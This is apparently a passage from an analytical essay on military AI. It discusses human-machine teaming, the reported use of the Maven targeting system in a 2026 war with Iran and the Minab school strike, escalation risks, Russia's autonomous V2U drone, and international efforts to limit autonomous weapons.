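Maven's older accuracy figures were 84 percent for an analyst working alone and 60 percent for the software. An analyst who accepted every label from the software would therefore drop to 60 percent. The team does better than either member only if the analyst catches the software's mistakes without rejecting its correct labels.

The objection is also moral. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. She compares the operator, who shields the system and its makers from blame, to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the passengers. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Noah Sylvia of RUSI regards legal and moral accountability as the big question about AI in war. It seems unfair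 to hold a reviewer solely responsible for approving a target if the reviewer had a minute to decide and the file looked complete, because the officers who set that pace and bought that system made the more important choices.

Nurkin and Siegel would have to base their reply on their program of training and testing. A 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey gives that program some support and is a good argument for letting operators try to break their machines. People who had experienced automation failures during training became less complacent afterwards, although the risk didn't disappear.

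But training can't give an operator more time or supply information missing from the screen. A well-trained analyst with 90 seconds and an old photograph may do no better than a novice. So human-centered teaming also needs a limit on pace, with enough reviewers for the number of targets and permission to let a target go when nobody has checked it. Nurkin and Siegel don't propose such a limit, which would reduce the speed they want from teaming.

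### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The platform, which had grown well beyond tagging drone footage, combined satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, and then drew up strike plans.

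The US military had gained the speed that Nurkin and Siegel had hoped for. Admiral Brad Cooper, who had been on Nurkin's 2023 panel about Task Force 59, now led US Central Command, and he said that with AI, work that used to take hours or days took seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that threat warnings reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes.

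One team reviewing a thousand targets in a day would have about 86 seconds for each, and ten teams sharing the work would have a little over 14 minutes. The real figures are unknown, and staff may have studied many of the targets before the war. But Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers' time windows were "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow.

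The worst known mistake came on the first day, when Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts are 175 or higher. US officials have told several news organizations that American forces carried out the strike.

Early accounts blamed people for the strike on an Iranian school. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that officials told the New York Times AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled the school a target and passed that label to Central Command. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information identified the school. But reviewers who had only the old information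 would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

Later reports gave AI a larger role in the strike. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that cited flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

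Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March the company's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, had said that people would remember the campaign as the first large-scale combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Both statements could be true, since software can speed up a campaign without causing a particular error. But a company that takes credit for the pace of the strikes shares responsibility for the effects of that pace.

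These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. A person may have entered the wrong label, Maven may have passed it on as a recommendation, and another person may have approved it based on the same old data. In that case, having people at both ends of the process didn't prevent the strike on the school. Training analysts to catch hallucinations wouldn't have helped either, because the software would have accurately repeated a human mistake.

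Better teaming might have helped. Years before the strike, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a note about them. Investigators found that targeting staff had missed the note and that the military's systems didn't share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Nurkin and Siegel wrote that AI could bring analysts such "unknown knowns", things that someone had observed and everyone else had ignored or forgotten. They also praised REASON, a research program announced in January 2023 to build software that looks for missing sources and weak arguments in an analyst's report. A similar tool for targeting could search for reasons *not* to strike. Lewis says that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

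Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings on the school strike in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by November 26. The public doesn't know who approved the target, how long that person looked at it, or whether Maven's recommendation affected the decision. A slower process might not have saved the school, because the label was already wrong and more time would have helped only if someone had used it to compare new images with old ones. There is also no public count of mistakes among the other 13,000 targets, so it is not yet clear whether Maven made American targeting more or less accurate.

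## Escalation risks and rules for military autonomy

The missiles hit the school in Minab when the country was already at war. Nurkin and Siegel also worry about how human-machine teams might affect conflicts that are still small or have not yet started, and they give two examples.

### Attacks on the controllers

The first risk is that an enemy may respond to American drone swarms by attacking their controllers. Shooting down one of hundreds of cheap drones gains little, and the controllers are fewer and harder to replace.

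They could be on a ship, at an allied air base or in a command center in the United States. They are lawful targets in wartime. But a missile that kills twenty of them at a base in Japan also brings the war to Japanese soil and might draw in a government that had hoped to stay out.

In Ukraine, both sides already hunt drone pilots, and Russia's Rubicon unit specializes in it. Most of those pilots work fairly close to the front, so attacks on them have not spread the war to new countries. Controllers in a Pacific war could be much further from the front.

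More autonomy would reduce this danger. If a swarm needs no human control after launch, the enemy has no controllers to hit during the attack, but nobody can call the attack off. Nurkin and Siegel want both to protect people and to keep human judgment at the center, but they don't discuss this trade-off.

### A border patrolled by machines

In the second example, an AI-enabled machine patrols a disputed border. If the other side shoots at it, no soldier dies, and the government that loses it faces less pressure to retaliate. Nurkin had made a similar point in 2020 about jammers and other "non-kinetic" weapons, which can let a military respond without unnecessary escalation.

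Nurkin and Siegel then ask how many downed drones the United States would tolerate. They cite no cases, but there are several. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and Washington protested but did not retaliate with force. Yemen's Houthi forces have shot down more than a dozen Reapers since late 2023.

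States tolerate the loss of drones, but this makes drones safer to shoot at. If each loss is a tenth as likely to start a crisis but losses happen ten times as often, the overall risk is the same. Neither side knows exactly how many losses a state will tolerate. An opponent that has destroyed nine drones without punishment will probably expect to get away with destroying a tenth. A government could announce its limit in advance, but the opponent would then know how many drones it could destroy without punishment.

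The consequences are harder to predict if the machine causes an unprovoked death across the border. Nurkin and Siegel imagine that it "recommends or makes a bad decision", which covers two situations. If the machine only recommended the shot, a person approved it, and the other government will probably hold that person's superiors responsible. If the machine fired by itself, its owner can blame a malfunction, but a government that had ordered the killing would make the same claim.

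Iran has never accepted that the *Vincennes* shot down its airliner by accident in 1988, even though investigators could question the ship's human crew. Before anyone died, a state that put an armed machine on a border would need to arrange for records that outsiders could check and a quick way to reach the other government. Nurkin and Siegel don't propose either measure.

### War games before live tests

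Their remedy is to study such possibilities in advance. They want the United States and its allies to hold repeated war games, from seminars to live exercises, and to run computer simulations. The results would then inform live tests of the machines. For the border patrol, the program might look like this:

1. In a seminar, officers and diplomats discuss which losses would call for a response.
2. In a tabletop game, two teams play the rival governments. The umpire announces that a sixth drone is down, or that a farmer is dead, and each team decides what to do.
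3. A simulation repeats the crisis thousands of times with different assumptions about each side's patience.
4. In a live test, a real machine patrols a mock border while testers jam it and feed it false readings.

Such games can reveal dangers that planners have missed. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. But the players know that nobody has really died. A live test can show whether a machine stays on its side of a line, but not how Beijing would react if the machine crossed it.

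Nurkin knows these methods well, since his company designs war games. That also gives him a commercial interest in them.

Nurkin and Siegel's first reason for the games is to "preempt arguments" that the Pentagon hasn't thought about the long-term effects. Their second is to find the best uses and prepare for the risks. A military that mainly wants to answer its critics may stop playing once it gets a reassuring result. Nurkin and Siegel's proposal would be stronger if they had said what kind of result should make the Pentagon change or abandon a system.

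### Nurkin's approach to rules

Nurkin and Siegel want the Pentagon to build on its existing rules. They praise its "commendable energy" on ethics and safety and cite two documents.

The first is the AI ethics principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" bears most directly on weapons, because it means people can switch off a system that behaves in ways they didn't intend.

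The second is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department released on February 16, 2023, at the end of a conference in The Hague. The declaration, which has no legal force, listed twelve best practices for endorsing states, including extensive testing and human control and oversight.

Nurkin and Siegel regard ethics and safety guidelines as "a process to follow rather than an end state to be achieved". This makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, since a rule written for the image software of 2023 may be of little use for a swarm in 2026. But a government can keep a process going for years without committing to anything. Nurkin and Siegel's five questions about agency still have no official answers.

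Nurkin was interested in shared rules before he worked with Siegel. In 2020 he called for the United States and its allies to cooperate on technical standards and on the ethics and safety of new technology, largely so that their forces could operate together. Shared ethical standards are partly a practical matter for allies. If an American pilot led a group of Australian wingman drones, and Australia required a person to approve every shot but the United States didn't, the pilot would need to know before takeoff which rule applied.

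A few weeks later he gave a broader reason. Atlantic Council's *Nurkin discusses the Five Revolutions on Armada International podcast* (2021) quotes him as saying that some agreement on how to use emerging technologies can be "very very helpful in countering the less-forward applications". He seems to use "less-forward" to mean harmful. An agreed standard makes it easier to criticize a state that breaks it and to organize sanctions against it. The standard has much less effect on states that never accepted it, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed the American declaration.

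Nurkin has said little in public about autonomous weapons themselves. In a talk for the security association ITSS Verona, he counted them among the "exquisite concepts" (defense jargon for very advanced and usually expensive ones) that militaries were starting to deploy. He called these weapons ethically controversial, but in the published extract he doesn't take a side. The talk very probably took place in 2021. The Atlantic Council dates it to September 25 without a year, and ITSS Verona (2021) posted another interview from the same series, with the same interviewer, on September 23. ITSS Verona's *The disruptive power of AI applied to drones*, which seems to present the same conversation as the talk, is undated.

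In their 2023 report, Nurkin and Siegel don't endorse a treaty or ban. They also don't discuss Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon issued a new version in January 2023, while they were doing their research. Their silence isn't evidence that they oppose a ban or approve of the directive.

### Public fear and the messaging campaign

Nurkin and Siegel think that fears of fully autonomous weapons, and of "singularities" in which AI escapes human control, may skew what some people believe about human-machine teaming. They recommend a "coherent and consistent campaign" aimed at the Pentagon, Congress and the wider public. It would stress the military advantages and possible savings, the steps the Pentagon takes to keep AI safe, and the central role of people.

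They have a point, since most military AI isn't a weapon. But they combine two very different fears. In 2023, a machine taking over the world was speculative, while engineers in several countries were developing drones that pick their own targets.

The proposed campaign also leaves out failures. Voters and members of Congress, like operators, need to know where the machines break down, including their error rates and the results of investigations. A campaign that presents only advantages and safeguards is advertising, and the advice is awkward coming from a report sponsored by an arms manufacturer. After Minab, the Pentagon would do more for public trust by publishing its findings.

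### Russia's V2U drone

By 2026, the fear of fully autonomous weapons had a specific basis. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. The V2U carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and flies 40 to 60 kilometers, or more than 100 with a gasoline engine.

V2U drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have reached them. Those from October and November had no modem or any other outside link, which is the main evidence that they operate autonomously. They navigate without GPS, and an onboard Nvidia computer runs image-recognition software that can pick out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

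The lack of a radio shows that nobody steered these drones by remote control, but someone could still have loaded a target before launch. CSIS therefore relies on the drones' behavior as evidence that they chose their own targets. In the most disturbing case, from May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But V2Us still had modems a month or two later, so a person may have intervened in that attack. CSIS also thinks the drones may recognize each other by markings painted on their wings, though it acknowledges that this is an inference.

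The word "likely" is justified because the software and the missing modem together are strong evidence. CSIS reports that Russia has kept using and refining the drone despite civilian casualties.

Ukraine may also have used fully autonomous weapons. An earlier CSIS study of Ukrainian forces called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and found that human oversight was still critical in decisions to attack. But Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report, published on June 10, which claims that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The claim is unconfirmed.

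Jamming gives both armies a reason to make drones more autonomous, because an enemy can't jam a control link that doesn't exist. Russia's Molniya drone is an intermediate case. The operator locks onto a target, and if the link fails, the drone completes the attack by itself. Because a person has chosen the target, the Molniya isn't an autonomous weapon. The first model cost about $300, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of a later version in September 2025. Moving from a Molniya to a V2U mostly requires better onboard computing and software.

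### The case for binding limits

The V2U drone is a good argument for legally binding rules. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, but software can recognize vehicles and human activity without being able to identify who is in a vehicle. Without a radio link, nobody can stop the drone when a bus drives into view. A voluntary declaration won't prevent this if the country that builds the drone hasn't signed it.

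The technology is also spreading. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, reports that armed groups have used drones in at least nine African countries, and that open-source software and cheap sensors keep making such weapons easier to build. It also describes a Chinese mothership drone with a range of 6,400 kilometers that can carry 100 autonomous drones.

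In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross made one of the most careful proposals. The proposal would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people. It would limit the rest by type of target, the area and length of the operation, and the presence of civilians. It would also require humans to supervise them.

The best argument against a treaty on autonomy is that the states that most need restraining would stay out or cheat. Such a treaty would be unusually hard to enforce, because inspectors who examined a drone in a warehouse could not tell what software it would run the next day. Controls on parts don't look promising either. CSIS found that more than half of 705 AI-related components in Russian drones came from U.S.-based companies, despite sanctions. Countries that obeyed a ban would give up a weapon that works under jamming,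 while their enemies kept it. A badly drafted ban could also outlaw the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles.

Supporters of a treaty can answer that a rule may work even if some countries don't accept it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines, but most countries did, and their armies destroyed tens of millions of mines. But five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) have recently left the treaty because they feared an attack. The precedent suggests that a ban can change what most armies consider normal but weakens where governments feel most threatened.

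The jamming objection is weaker against Red Cross-style limits than against a total ban. A state could still let a drone without a radio link attack radars or tanks for twenty minutes in an area empty of civilians, if the treaty's supervision rule didn't require constant contact. Whether to require constant contact is probably the hardest drafting question. These limits would leave loyal wingmen and Maven largely unaffected, since people direct both, but would restrict swarms more. They would not solve the problem of inspection and would not have stopped Russia from building the V2U.

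### The rules in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons. The United States has had its own policy, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The January 2023 version required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials had to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive weapons supervised by people. The deputy secretary of defense could waive the review in urgent cases. The directive binds only the Pentagon, which can rewrite it without asking Congress.

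There is now pressure to rethink these definitions. On June 5, 2026, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the secretary of defense new instructions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which begins with the memorandum, argues for treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Targeting software could then face the kind of review that the Pentagon gives to an autonomous drone. The proposal resembles Nurkin and Siegel's decision to count software as a member of the team.

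The State Department revised the political declaration in November 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Since then, American enthusiasm for such norms has faded. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that the 2025 National Security Strategy commits America to dominating autonomous weapons, and that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, issued a memo on speeding up military AI in January 2026.

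The Hague conference has grown into a series of summits known as REAIM. In September 2025, an expert commission attached to the summits recommended that people remain responsible for military AI from design to use, and that no AI program ever be able to authorize a nuclear strike. CIGI compares advocating such rules now to "screaming into the void". At the February 2026 summit in Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not sign. Nurkin and Siegel had urged Washington to continue leading on ethics, which assumed that the government wanted to lead.

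The UN talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2023 the treaty's members asked government experts to draft the elements of an agreement by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. In November 2025, 156 countries in a General Assembly committee voted for a resolution supporting progress on the issue. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against it.

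States were due to vote at the end of 2026 on whether to continue the Geneva effort, according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. The article criticizes a "ban or bust" attitude to the talks, in which anything short of a ban looks like failure. It argues that this attitude may hide both the points on which states already agree and how many other disagreements remain.
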